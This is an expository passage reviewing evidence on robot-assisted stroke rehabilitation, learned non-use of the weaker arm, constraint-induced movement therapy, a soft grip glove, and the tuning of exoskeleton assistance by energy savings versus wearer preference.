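The same overview describes two trials in which a higher dose of robot training led to better outcomes. It also reports that a machine that moved the arm for the patient at high intensity was no better for motor recovery than low-intensity usual care, so repetition without effort from the patient seems to do little. This supports the premise that effort helps recovery when compared with no effort, but the difference between moderate and high effort could still be small.

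### Robots against therapists in gait training

The guidance hypothesis predicts that people who can already walk will gain less from a robot that guides every step than from a therapist who helps only when necessary. Hornby, Campbell and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Enhanced gait-related improvements after therapist- versus robotic-assisted locomotor training* with 48 people who could walk but had long-standing difficulties after a stroke. Each had 12 half-hour treadmill sessions, either with a robot that guided both legs symmetrically or with a single therapist who helped as needed. Both groups walked at similar speeds.

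In *Feasibility and effects of patient-cooperative robot-aided gait training* (Schück, Labruyère and colleagues, 2012), people's self-chosen walking speed rose by 0.13 metres per second with the therapist and 0.07 with the robot. The difference is 3.6 metres per minute, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation of individual gains. It was larger among people with milder difficulties. People in the therapist group also spent longer standing on the weak leg during each step. According to The Daily Star's *Human touch helps stroke survivors regain mobility*, the changes lasted for up to six months.

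The gap was larger in a trial of people whose strokes were less than six months old. *Multicenter randomized clinical trial evaluating the effectiveness of the Lokomat* (Hidler, Nichols and colleagues, 2009) compared the robot with conventional gait training by therapists. Sixty-three people completed 24 one-hour sessions. Walking speed rose by 0.25 metres per second with conventional training and 0.12 with the Lokomat, and the difference remained three months later. Schück and colleagues list a third trial, by Husemann and colleagues, in which speed rose by 0.08 with therapists and 0.05 with the robot after four weeks.

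Trials like these are open to bias. PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, gives the trial by Hidler and colleagues 5 out of 10. The people who measured walking knew who had trained with the robot, and the researchers did not analyse all participants in their assigned groups. If people who did badly with one kind of training were more likely to drop out, the results would make that training look more effective than it was.

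Both of the larger trials fit the premise that less help leads to better recovery, but the groups differed in more than effort. The robot guided both legs in a symmetrical pattern, while the therapists' patients had to balance and put weight on the weak leg, and time spent standing on that leg was one of the measures that improved. Conventional training can also include walking on the floor, which is closer to the test than stepping in a frame. The therapists' patients may have gained more because their training was more like walking, regardless of how much effort they made.

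A German trial with more severely affected patients had the opposite result. In *Repetitive locomotor training and physiotherapy improve walking*, Pohl, Werner and colleagues studied 155 people who could not walk independently after a recent stroke. One group had only physiotherapy, and the other spent the same total time on physiotherapy and practice with a machine that assists stepping. After four weeks, the machine group was better at walking and everyday activities. In *Locomotor training in subacute stroke patients*, the German report of the trial, Werner, Pohl and colleagues attribute the result to more intensive practice.

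These patients could hardly practice without help, so they took many more steps with the machine. Hornby and colleagues also suggested that robots might be more effective for people who cannot walk, although their trial included only people who could walk.

### The largest arm trial

In *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019) recruited 770 people in the UK whose first stroke had happened between one week and five years earlier. Their arms were badly affected, with an average score of 8.4 out of 57 on the Action Research Arm Test, which measures the ability to grasp, grip, pinch and make larger arm movements.

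The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of three groups. The first had robot training and the second practised everyday tasks with a therapist. Both groups trained for 45 minutes three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of usual care. The third had usual care alone. Success required an improvement of 3 to 6 points on the arm test, depending on the starting score. At three months, 44% of the robot group had succeeded, compared with 50% of the therapist group and 42% of the usual-care group. None of the differences was statistically significant.

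Fugl-Meyer scores, however, were 2.8 points higher after robot training than after usual care, and 3.0 points higher after extra training with a therapist. Three months after training ended, the robot group was still 2.5 points ahead of the usual care group. These are gains in ability without the robot, but they are below the smallest difference the researchers thought would matter to patients, which was 4 points soon after a stroke and 5.25 points later on. The robot group also managed everyday activities less well at three months than the group who had practised them with a therapist.

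RATULS doesn't show whether effort matters, because the robot adjusted its help to what each patient could do, and no group used a version that didn't. The two kinds of extra training also differed in content. The robot programme had no gripping or pinching practice, although the main test measures both. Patients knew which group they were in. Three-month results were missing for 20% of the usual-care group, mostly because they were disappointed not to get extra training, and for 10% of each of the other groups.

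An earlier American trial of the same robot compared more similar kinds of practice. According to Rodgers and colleagues, therapists in that trial tried to reproduce the form and intensity of the robot's movements, and their patients' results did not differ significantly from those of patients who trained with the robot.

Pooled results from smaller trials look better for robots. Rodgers and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, which combined 45 trials with 1,619 participants. Robot training improved arm function by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the other groups. Another review they cite found no difference when the other group had the same amount or intensity of conventional therapy, so extra training may explain part of the advantage. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a newer review, by Boardsworth and colleagues (2025), that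 found a small average benefit even when both groups had the same dose of therapy. Boardsworth and colleagues listed how much the robot helps among the features that might change the result.

### Trials in which only the help differed

Choudhuri and colleagues looked specifically for randomised trials in which both groups used the same kind of robot training for the same time and only the help differed. Their search ran to November 2025 and found 13, with between 13 and 74 participants each. In nine of these, all in people who had had strokes, they could compare Fugl-Meyer scores. The table shows seven of the nine, rearranged so that the group with more physical help always comes first:

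| More help | Less help | People in each group | Points gained with more help | Points gained with less help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand robot helps in every session | Helps in half the sessions | 7 and 6 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Finger robot, high help | Finger robot, low help | 15 and 15 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Finger robot helps physically | Help on the screen only | 15 and 15 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Hand exoskeleton helps | No help | 9 and 10 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
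| Motorised arm support | Spring arm support | 10 and 9 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Arm robot fills in the patient's deficit | No force | 10 and 9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Constant guidance of the arm | Help as needed | 19 and 19 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

People take the Fugl-Meyer examination without the robot, so the table shows what they could do unaided. However, they were tested right after training, and the guidance hypothesis is about what people retain later.

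Choudhuri and colleagues combined all nine trials and found an advantage of 0.43 standard deviations for the experimental groups, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.86. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low. This average cannot show whether more help is better, because the experimental group got more help in some trials and less in others. In the last row of the table, for example, the experimental group was the one that got help as needed. Counting more help as positive in every row and combining the seven trials by a similar method gives an advantage of 0.01 standard deviations for more help, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.45. The amount of help therefore made no visible difference on average, but the interval includes moderate effects in either direction.

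The strongest support for withholding help comes from the trial in that last row, by Cho and Song (2019). Its 38 participants had mild impairments and trained for 40 minutes three times a week over six weeks. Those who got help only as needed gained twice as many points as those who got constant guidance. But the average gain of 4.0 points is below the 5.25 that Rodgers and colleagues use as the smallest important change for people long after a stroke.

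The first row shows the largest advantage for more help, but the groups were very small and unequal at the start. *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy* (Liu, Li and Lamontagne, 2018) reports that the people who got help in every session were on average 14 months past their strokes and started at 40 points. The others were 58 months past their strokes and started at 50, so they had less room to improve.

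The finger-robot trial comparing high and low help comes closest to testing the effect of effort. The high-help group succeeded at about 82% of movements and the low-help group at about 55%. After nine one-hour sessions, the two groups' gains did not differ significantly. The high-help group tended to do better on recovery, pinch strength and motivation, especially among people with more severe impairments. But with 15 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more, which is more than either group gained. The low-help group also failed more often, so discouragement could have cancelled out a benefit from greater effort.

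The two trials missing from the table compared help that followed the patient's intention with help that did not. In both, recorded brain signals controlled a device that moved the paralysed hand. In the smaller trial, with 30 people, patients whose device moved when they tried to move gained 3.4 points on a shortened 54-point scale, while those whose device moved independently of their attempts gained 0.4. In the larger trial, with 74 people, the corresponding gains were 4.7 and 2.7 points, but they varied so much between individuals that the difference could easily be chance. The smaller trial supports the idea that the sensation of movement should coincide with the attempt, while the larger one is inconclusive.

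Trials of other conditions and outcomes are just as mixed. In 14 people with spinal cord injuries, help as needed was no better than a fixed form of help that the user triggered. In another trial, 14 people who had had a stroke practised reaching while a robot supported the arm's weight. The researchers reduced this support step by step for one group, which gained more strength and a larger reaching area than the group with full support throughout.

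Choudhuri and colleagues excluded the trials in which effort differed most, two that compared active with passive movement and three that compared help with resistance, because the groups would have worked at different levels. Their combined result therefore does not cover training against resistance. The exclusion was reasonable because they wanted to isolate the effect of the robot's help, but testing whether effort improves recovery requires comparing groups that differ in effort.

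Several of these results suggest that the best amount of help depends on how severe the impairment is. *Impact of the robotic-assistance level on upper extremity function in stroke patients* (2022) likewise concludes that people with severe to moderate impairment should get more help from the robot, and those with moderate to mild impairment less. The help levels in that analysis were not assigned at random, so people who got more help may have differed in other ways. Choudhuri and colleagues found that severity explained none of the variation between their nine trials, but nine small trials with different robots are too few to reveal such a pattern.

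### The trial that would separate effort from practice

Wolbrecht and colleagues proposed a cleaner test, in which two groups of patients would make the same movements with Pneu-WREX at different forgetting rates. The group with the higher rate would have to supply more of the force, so any difference in recovery could be attributed to effort.

In the earlier calculation, lowering the robot's forgetting factor from 0.95 to 0.8 raised the person's share of the 40 N load from 11.4 N to 20 N, an increase of about 75%. An observer might not notice any difference in how the arm moved.

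There is no sign that anyone has run this trial. None of the 13 trials in Choudhuri and colleagues' review varied a forgetting rate. The review's selection rules would have excluded such a trial, because its groups would differ in effort by design, but none of the excluded trials described in the review is of this kind either.

A weakness of the design is that the group that makes more effort also makes larger errors. In the same calculation, the person's force always settles at twice the shortfall, so people work harder only because they miss by more. Because people also learn from errors, effort and error could each explain a better recovery in that group.

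Pneu-WREX's errors of under 2 cm may be too small to matter. Researchers could also raise effort without changing the robot, by asking one group to push harder or by rewarding force in the on-screen game. Israel and colleagues' participants pushed harder when asked, at least for a short time. It is not known whether patients would keep this up over weeks of training.

The trial would need many patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly 15.7 divided by the square of the difference, measured in standard deviations. That is about 28 patients per group if the true difference is 0.76, as in Cho and Song's trial, but more than 600 if it is 0.16, as in the trial of high and low help with the finger robot. The largest of the 13 trials had 74 people in total.

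The researchers would also have to measure patients' ability again months after the last session, because a group that got more help might do as well as the other on the last day and fall behind later, as the guidance hypothesis predicts. The group that worked harder might tire sooner and, if the researchers did not require the same number of movements from both groups, complete fewer of them. The comparison would then mix effort with the amount of practice, which the design is meant to avoid.

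## Choosing the stronger arm after a stroke

Patients in the RATULS trial trained with the robot for two and a quarter hours a week and chose for themselves which arm to use the rest of the time. Many people who have had a stroke reach with the stronger arm even for things the weaker one could manage. Under the simplest rule for revealed preference, they prefer the stronger arm, so a device that made that arm easier to use would be giving them what they want. The weaker arm would then get less practice, and after some months it might no longer manage those things.

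*Combined Individual Experience and Accelerometry Measurement of Upper Limb Use* cites a study in which 52% of stroke survivors did not use the affected hand for daily activities at home, although they had shown in a clinic that they could. "Stroke recovery: he can but does he?" first described this pattern in 1979.

Just after a stroke, people often have to rely on the stronger arm. Ballester, Winstein and Schweighofer (2022) explain in *Virtuous and Vicious Cycles of Arm Use and Function Post-stroke* that the weaker arm may then recover while the preference for the stronger arm remains, partly because early attempts to use the weaker one failed. Researchers call this *learned non-use*. The greater effort of moving the weaker arm can add to it, as can impaired sensation and attention from the stroke.

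### How a simulated patient gives up on an arm

Han, Arbib and Schweighofer (2008), in *Stroke Rehabilitation Reaches a Threshold*, simulated a patient who reaches from the centre of a circle to targets placed at random around it. One part of the software moves the arms, using 500 simulated neurons per arm that each pull the hand in a preferred direction. Another part chooses which arm to use by comparing the expected reward for each. The reward is higher when the hand heads straight for the target, and using the arm on the target's side adds a bonus of 0.2.

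The choice is partly random. If the expected reward is the same for both arms, the software picks each half the time. If it is 0.1 lower for the weaker arm, the software picks that arm 27% of the time, and if it is 0.2 lower, 12%. A modest difference in expected success therefore produces what looks like a strong preference.

After each reach, the software moves its expected reward for that arm towards the reward it received. The arm's neurons also shift, both to correct the error in direction and towards the directions in which the arm reaches most often.

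To simulate a stroke, the researchers deleted the neurons that move the right arm in a quarter of all directions. Right-arm reaches in those directions became inaccurate and received little reward, so the software began to use the left arm instead. Over the next 500 reaches, the right arm's aim improved because each miss helped retune the surviving neurons. But the software chose that arm less and less, because its reaches were still too inaccurate to receive a good reward.

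The researchers then made the software use the weaker arm for a set number of reaches, as a therapist might, and afterwards let it choose freely for 3,000 more. After 200 forced reaches, use of the weaker arm soon fell back to almost nothing. After 400 it held steady, and after 800 it kept rising without more therapy. Han and colleagues put the threshold at 420 forced reaches. Below that, the neurons drifted towards directions the arm still used, so the arm's aim in the damaged directions got worse.

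The figure of 420 does not indicate how much therapy a person needs. It rises with the size of the simulated stroke, and the paper acknowledges that there is little evidence that real strokes remove control of one set of directions. The more important prediction is that two patients who finish therapy with nearly the same ability can then steadily diverge.

### Two patients, four months at a time

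Hidaka, Han and colleagues (2012), in *Use It and Improve It or Lose It*, reduced the idea to two equations that they could fit to patients' records. *Function* is how well the weaker arm does on a test, and *use* is how much the person uses it in daily life. Both run from 0 to 1, and one step is four months:

next function = (1 − a) × function + a × use

use = 1 / (1 + e^−(b × function − c))

In the first equation, function moves towards the level of use at a rate set by *a*. In the second, use rises with function along an S-shaped curve. A high *b* means that good function translates readily into use, and Hidaka and colleagues interpret *b* as the person's confidence in the arm. A high *c* means a strong bias towards using the other arm.

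Suppose a is 0.6, b is 7 and c is 3.5. Anna finishes therapy with a function of 0.55 and Ben with 0.45. Ben's use is 0.41, so his function four months later is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.43. Carrying on in the same way gives:

| Months after therapy | Anna's function | Anna's use | Ben's function | Ben's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
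| 16 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The threshold for arm function here is 0.5. At every point Ben uses his weaker arm about as much as its present function seems to justify, and its function declines until it justifies very little use, though he never decides to give the arm up. More therapy or more confidence could put him above the threshold. If b were 8 instead of 7, the threshold would drop to 0.37, and Ben's arm would improve from its present function.

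### Two weeks in a mitt

Constraint-induced movement therapy temporarily stops patients from relying on the stronger hand by keeping it in a mitt while they practise with the weaker one. The EXCITE trial, reported in *Effect of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy on Upper Extremity Function* (Wolf, Winstein and colleagues, 2006), tested this at seven American institutions with 222 people who had had a stroke three to nine months earlier. All could move the wrist and fingers of the weaker arm somewhat, but none used that arm much in daily life.

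Everyone gave written consent. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to the mitt, which they aimed to wear for 90% of their waking hours over 14 days. On weekdays they also practised with a therapist for up to six hours. They signed a contract about wearing the mitt, and a sensor inside it recorded whether they wore it at home. The other 116 people continued with usual care, which for about half of them meant no treatment.

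The researchers timed people on everyday arm tasks, such as lifting a can or turning a key. In interviews, the participants also rated how much they used the weaker arm for 30 daily activities, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (as much as before the stroke).

| Measure | Group | Start | After two weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on arm tasks (seconds) | Mitt | 19.3 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| | Usual care | 24.0 | 22.2 | 17.7 |
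| Use of weaker arm (0 to 5) | Mitt | 1.21 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| | Usual care | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.65 |

People wore the mitt for two weeks, and a year later they were still using the weaker arm much more than before, so their earlier choices had not been a fixed preference. Wearing the mitt does not seem to have made people more likely to withdraw, as five people left that group during the two weeks and seven left usual care.

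The mitt group's use score rose by 0.43 points more than the other group's over the year (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.80). About a quarter of participants missed the final assessment. When the researchers assumed that none of these people had changed, the difference fell to 0.33 and the interval just included zero. The scores are also self-reported in an interview, and according to *Quantification of daily upper arm use after stroke*, such reports often fail to reflect how much people use the arm. However, changes on an earlier version of the interview correlated closely with changes recorded by motion sensors (0.91).

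This trial cannot separate the effect of the mitt from the effect of practice, because the mitt wearers also practised far more than the others. Wolf and colleagues say that usual care given with the same intensity might have worked as well. Ballester and colleagues estimate that the treatment suits only about 15% of people who have had a stroke. They add that patients often dislike the mitt, which also prevents the two-handed tasks that make up most of what people do with their arms.

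The usual-care group's results don't fit well with the idea of a downward spiral. Its members were largely free to favour the stronger arm for a year, yet on average their weaker arm got faster and they used it more. Some of this improvement was probably spontaneous recovery, which can hide a loss from disuse. They could have the mitt treatment after that year, and according to *Correlation of Motor-Task Related Brain Activation Changes With Motor Performance Changes*, earlier treatment had a larger effect but outcomes evened out in the long term. A year of choosing the stronger arm therefore did not, on average, prevent recovery.

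### Looking for the threshold in patients

The threshold predicts that some people will use the weaker arm more over time and others will use it less, a difference that averages can hide. *A Functional Threshold for Long-Term Use of Hand and Arm Function*, published in 2009, looked for the threshold in the EXCITE records. It measured function by how well people moved the weaker arm just after therapy, rated from 0 to 5. Ballester and colleagues report that about two-thirds of people who scored above 3.5 used the arm more a year later, while use declined among those who scored below 3.5.

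The mitt group's average score right after treatment was only 2.69, so many participants were probably below the threshold. But the group's average use hardly fell over the year, from 2.24 to 2.13. If the threshold is real, either most people below it declined slowly or other people's gains offset their decline.

Hidaka and colleagues followed 48 people from the mitt group for two years. Use rose in 14, fell in 12 and showed no clear change in 22. The researchers then compared their equations with simpler ones in which function depended only on earlier function. The records clearly favoured the equations that included use for 27 people and the simpler ones for 1, and were inconclusive for the other 20. This is the best evidence that using the arm affects its later function, though a person whose brain is healing well might both use the arm more and do better on the tests.

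The equations predicted use well, with an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.26 when the researchers guessed from another patient picked at random. For function, the average errors were 0.16 and 0.22, a much smaller improvement.

The records give less support to a threshold. The equations can have two stable levels, one high and one low, only if b is above 4, and the median b among people with reliable estimates was 2.20. With the median values of b and c, function and use settle at about 0.35 wherever they start, so a person with those values has no threshold to cross. Function gained in therapy will wear off unless the therapy also changes how readily the person uses the arm.

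The treatment may increase b. Among 22 people who had it a year late, the average b rose from 2.95 before treatment to 4.58 afterwards, while a and c hardly changed. They used the arm more than before at the same level of function, which fits the interpretation of b as confidence. The individual estimates are rough because each person had only three or four measurements both before and after the treatment.

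Later studies measured use with sensors. *Magnetically Counting Hand Movements* reports that, for most people with low scores on a block-moving test, the sensor detected no more hand movement at home than its false alarms would explain. In a study described by Ballester and colleagues, 30 people wore motion sensors for five days. Use of the weaker arm alone rose with ability only among the 16 people who scored above 50 on the Fugl-Meyer scale, from 5% to about 15% of the time they wore the sensors. Use of both arms together rose steadily across the whole range of scores, from 10% to 40%.

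Both results show that people need a certain level of function before they use the weaker arm by itself. Each study compared different people instead of following the same people over time, so neither shows that such use then keeps the arm improving. The DOSE trial followed people for six months after up to 60 hours of arm training. Those who were using the arm relatively often when training ended went on to use it more.

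The other half of the cycle, in which disuse makes the arm worse, is harder to observe. In 2016, *Computational neurorehabilitation* described this decline as a logical expectation that, as far as was known, no research had documented.

### A glove that makes the weaker hand worth using

The mitt works by blocking the stronger hand. A device could also make the weaker hand more useful, so that people choose it freely. In Han and colleagues' model, this raises the reward a person expects from the weaker arm. Ballester and colleagues describe an experiment in which software secretly reduced the errors that people with a weak arm made while reaching in a virtual scene. The participants credited themselves with the success and afterwards chose the weaker arm more often.

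Carbonhand, a soft glove, does something similar for grip. Sensors in the fingertips detect when the thumb, middle or ring finger presses on an object, and motors worn at the waist pull cords sewn along the fingers with up to 20 N each. The help increases and decreases with the strength of the wearer's grip. Unlike a robot that can carry a limp arm, the glove helps only after the wearer starts to grip.

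Kottink, Nikamp and colleagues (2024), in *Therapy effect on hand function after home use*, gave the glove to 63 people with long-standing hand problems. They wore it at home for six weeks, for whatever activities they liked, and averaged 47 minutes a day. Their grip strength without the glove rose by 1.9 kg from an average of 13.7 kg, and most of the gain remained four weeks after they stopped wearing it. They also got 7.7 seconds faster on a test of everyday hand tasks that had taken them nearly two minutes on average.

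Weeks of help from the glove did not weaken the hand on average. It is less certain that the glove strengthened the hand, because the trial had no control group and was sponsored by the glove's manufacturer. People had been getting faster on the hand tasks even before they received the glove, because they were repeating the test. Kottink and colleagues allowed for this by comparing later results with the last of the three starting tests, but practice may explain some of the later gain too. Wearing time ranged from 24 minutes to more than 186 hours. If the glove were responsible, one would expect people who wore it longer to gain more grip strength, but the difference was not significant.

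The trial provides little evidence about stroke in particular, because only 13 participants had neurological disorders and 5 of them dropped out. The average gain in grip was also well below the 5 kg that counts as a meaningful change after a stroke.

*Home rehabilitation supported by a wearable soft-robotic device for improving hand function* reports an earlier trial that did have a control group. The researchers randomly assigned 91 older adults to use a related glove for daily activities, to train with it at home or to have no treatment. After four weeks, unassisted grip had improved in the group that trained. Kottink and colleagues, some of whom worked on that trial, also saw signs of a gain in the daily-activities group, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

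The Carbonhand trial did not measure how often people used the affected hand without the glove. In a planned follow-up study, participants will wear motion sensors on both wrists before, during and after weeks with the glove. The results should show whether help with gripping changes which hand people choose.

### What a device would learn from arm choice

A kitchen robot might learn from experience which side to offer its user a mug on. If the user takes the mug with the stronger hand nine times out of ten, software that learned only from those choices would infer that the user prefers that hand or cannot use the other, and the robot would start offering the mug on the stronger side.

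In Hidaka and colleagues' equations, that convenience raises c, the pull towards the stronger arm. If c goes from 3.5 to 4, Anna, who left therapy with a function of 0.55, starts with a use of 0.46 instead of 0.59. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.68, so her arm declines as Ben's did. The robot would record her using the weaker hand less each month, which would seem to confirm that it had been right.

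What the robot learned from a person's choices would also depend on how quickly the person had to make them. In *Use of the non-paretic arm reflects a habitual behaviour in chronic stroke* (Sporn, Bonyadi and colleagues, 2025), 30 stroke survivors chose which arm to reach with for points. A robot recorded their movements and supported the weight of both arms, and the reaches were only 2 cm long. When the weaker arm would earn 20 points and the stronger one 10, people used the stronger arm in about 2% of trials with unlimited time and about 22% when they had to hurry.

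The stronger arm was not significantly faster, so Sporn and colleagues attribute the change to habit. Some participants said they favoured the stronger arm when "life gets busy". A robot that observed its user only during the rush before work would mistake this habit for a considered preference or a lack of ability.

In other cases, the robot's conclusion would be right. A user whose weaker hand cannot hold a full mug should get it on the stronger side, and so should a user who is in a hurry and carrying hot tea. The conclusion would also be right for someone whose arm has settled at a stable level, as seemed to happen with many of the 22 people whose use did not change over two years. Favouring the stronger hand may not reduce that person's later ability. Others may understand that it could reduce theirs and still prefer the easier hand.

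Reaching tests can help distinguish people who can't use their weaker arm from people who can but don't. *A metric for characterizing the arm nonuse workspace in poststroke individuals* (2024) describes a robot arm that presents points to reach for in the space around a person. The person first uses whichever arm they like and then only the weaker one. If they can reach a point with the weaker arm but don't when free to choose, that is a sign of non-use. If they can't reach it with the weaker arm, choosing the stronger one reflects what the weaker arm can do.

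Arm choice is also more informative over time than on any single day. Han and colleagues suggest giving some therapy, then pausing to track how often the person uses the weaker arm. If use rises during the pause, therapy can stop. If it stays low or falls, the person needs more therapy. The kitchen robot could run this check without extra equipment, as long as it kept offering the mug within reach of both hands.

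## Exoskeleton wearers and the energy they save

A healthy person who lets an exoskeleton do some of the walking is using it as its designers intended, unlike a stroke patient who leans on a therapy robot. Designers usually measure success by the fall in *metabolic rate*, the energy a person uses per unit of time, which researchers calculate from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the person's breath. But wearers do not always like the settings that save the most energy, and many cannot feel the saving.

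### Tuning by the wearer's breathing

An exoskeleton's *assistance profile* is the pattern of torque its motors apply over one stride. For an ankle device, four numbers can describe the profile: the peak torque, the time of the peak, the rise time and the fall time. The best values differ between people, so researchers search for each wearer's values as they walk, a method called *human-in-the-loop optimisation*. The wearer walks on a treadmill in a breathing mask while the motors apply one profile for about two minutes, and software estimates the wearer's metabolic rate. After several profiles, an algorithm ranks them by energy use, moves its estimate of the best profile towards those that used the least energy, and picks new profiles around that estimate.

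In the best-known early example, Zhang and colleagues (2017) minimised wearers' metabolic rate with an *evolution strategy*, according to *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026). This kind of algorithm improves a population of candidates from one generation to the next. A later study that also used an evolution strategy took 18 minutes to test the nine profiles in each generation.

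The search is slow partly because breathing takes time to reflect a change in the muscles' energy use. Suppose a walker uses 300 watts and a new profile would eventually lower that to 270. With a typical lag, the mask shows about 281 watts after 42 seconds and 272 after two minutes. The software fits a curve to the readings to estimate where they will settle, with an error of about 2%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Walking Economy With an Ankle Exoskeleton Prior to Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, add that some of the profiles people must try are uncomfortable, which can make the results inaccurate.

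How much energy an exoskeleton saves depends on what it is compared with. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, measured a saving of 16.6% compared with wearing their hip exoskeleton with its torque set to zero. They estimate a saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing the device, because carrying it takes energy. Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, put the saving from good devices at about 14% compared with walking without one, and the average over a decade of studies at 9.6%. In July 2026, *Enhancing sit-to-stand transitions and walking efficiency in older adults* reported that nine older adults used 13.6% less energy per metre with a soft suit switched on than with it switched off.

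### The help people liked and the help that saved more

In *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, Young, Foss and colleagues (2017) tested a hip exoskeleton on ten healthy people. It could help with flexion, which swings the thigh forward, or extension, which drives it back. Each person walked for ten minutes in each of nine conditions, in random order: four timings of flexion help, four of extension help, and no power. During each condition, the researchers asked whether the person preferred it to the previous one, and the person nodded or shook their head.

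Nine of the ten wearers preferred flexion help, although extension help tended to save more energy. At the best average timing for each, extension help saved 8.4% compared with the unpowered device and flexion help saved 6.1%. At their own best timings, six people used less energy with extension help and four used less with flexion help. So at least five of the nine who preferred flexion help saved less energy with it than with extension help, when each was timed best for them.

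Young and colleagues also found no relationship between preference and the change in metabolic rate across all the comparisons (p = 0.752). This doesn't rule out a link, because each person made only eight comparisons, and each depended on remembering how the previous ten minutes had felt. People did tend to prefer powered to unpowered walking, and powered walking usually took less energy.

Preference matched energy savings more closely in another experiment from the same laboratory. In *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, Young, Gannon and Ferris (2017) had ten people try two ways of controlling a hip exoskeleton. One followed the wearer's muscle signals and reduced energy use by 13%, and the other imitated the usual torque of a human hip and reduced it by 7%. More people preferred the muscle-signal controller, but it may also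 have felt more natural, so this does not show that they chose it for the energy savings.

### How large a saving has to be before people notice

People can choose the more efficient setting by feel only if they can feel the difference. The *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest change a person detects reliably, which by convention means answering correctly 75% of the time when guessing would be right half the time. If someone uses 300 watts to walk and has a just-noticeable difference of 10%, they will usually notice a change to 270 watts but may well miss a change to 290.

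Medrano and colleagues measured how large a change in energy use ten healthy people could notice while wearing ankle exoskeletons. The assistance changed every two minutes, and each time the wearer signalled with a thumb up or down whether they were working harder than before. Most people made about 100 comparisons over several days. The average just-noticeable difference was 22.7%, well above the 14% of energy that good devices save.

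The researchers fitted a curve that predicts how often a person answers correctly. For someone with the average threshold, it gives these results:

| Change in metabolic rate | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 5% | 56 |
| 9.6% | 61 |
| 14% | 66 |
| 22.7% | 75 |
| 40% | 87 |

A wearer would therefore misjudge a 14% saving about a third of the time. The most sensitive person had a threshold of 6.4% and would judge a 14% change correctly about 91 times in 100, while the least sensitive had a threshold of 69.9% and would judge it correctly about 56 times in 100. Three of the ten had thresholds below 9.6%, the average saving in the published studies.

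This helps to explain the hip experiment. Energy savings at the best flexion and extension timings differed by about two percentage points on average, so most of those wearers could hardly have chosen between the two kinds of help by energy. Their consistent preference for flexion help must have come from something else they could feel.

The threshold applies to conscious judgements over two minutes, and a saving may become easier to notice over an afternoon. People also adjust how they walk to reduce their energy use by around 5%, much less than the saving they can report, so the nervous system may respond to differences in energy use that they cannot consciously detect. Another study implies a threshold of about 10% for exercise cycling, though cyclists can feel the resistance of the pedals directly.

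### Wearers who set the help themselves

Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) let people set the torque and timing of an ankle exoskeleton. Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* describes two groups of 12 people, one familiar with exoskeletons and one not. Each person walked on a treadmill and touched points on a blank screen. One direction on the screen controlled the peak torque and the other its timing, but nobody told the participants what they were adjusting, and the layout changed between trials.

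People returned to similar settings, and those new to exoskeletons took one minute and 45 seconds on average to do so, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*. Their choices did not depend on height or weight, and neither newcomers nor experienced users chose the maximum torque. The newcomers wanted more help as the experiment went on, and the experienced users wanted much more than the newcomers did.

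These preferences were repeatable but changed with experience. The experiment did not measure metabolic rate, so it could not show how much energy people used at their preferred settings. Schäfer and colleagues measured it in 11 healthy people, all new to exoskeletons, who used a thumbstick to tune four timings in the torque of a hip device. Tuning took 11 minutes on average. The participants chose very different profiles, but each used 12% to 22% less energy than with the torque at zero. Shifting any one timing by up to 8% of the stride did not significantly change the saving.

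So within that range, people could follow their preferences without using much more energy. But Schäfer and colleagues fixed the peak torque at 12 N m, so participants could not lower it. All participants also started from the same settings, and some explored only part of the range. Nobody also went through an energy-based search, so the study doesn't show how much more energy each person could have saved.

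Even when wearers chose the settings themselves, they felt less in control with the exoskeleton's help than with its torque at zero. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, their average rating of control fell from 0.80 to 0.49. Software can also infer a preferred setting by asking wearers to choose between pairs of settings, so they don't have to search by hand.

### Why the first day can mislead

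Tuning algorithms tend to start with a wearer who doesn't yet know how to use the device. In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance* (2021), Poggensee and Collins followed 15 novices who walked in ankle exoskeletons on six days. On the first day, a generic profile saved them 10% of the energy they used walking in the device at zero torque. After training, the same profile saved one group 31%, and a profile tuned to each wearer in that group saved 39%. Training provided about half of the total saving and customisation about a quarter.

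On average, participants needed 109 minutes of assisted walking to come within 5% of their best performance, much longer than most exoskeleton experiments last. The kind of training also mattered:

| Training | Minutes to level off | Final saving with the generic profile |
|---|---|---|
| Always the generic profile | 218 | 28% |
| Profiles that varied widely at first, then less | 131 | 31% |
| Profiles that varied widely every day | 81 | 17.5% |

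The last group's energy savings levelled off soonest but were much smaller, so Poggensee and Collins do not count its members as experts. The groups were small, and the large savings came from a laboratory system whose motors were not mounted on the wearer's body.

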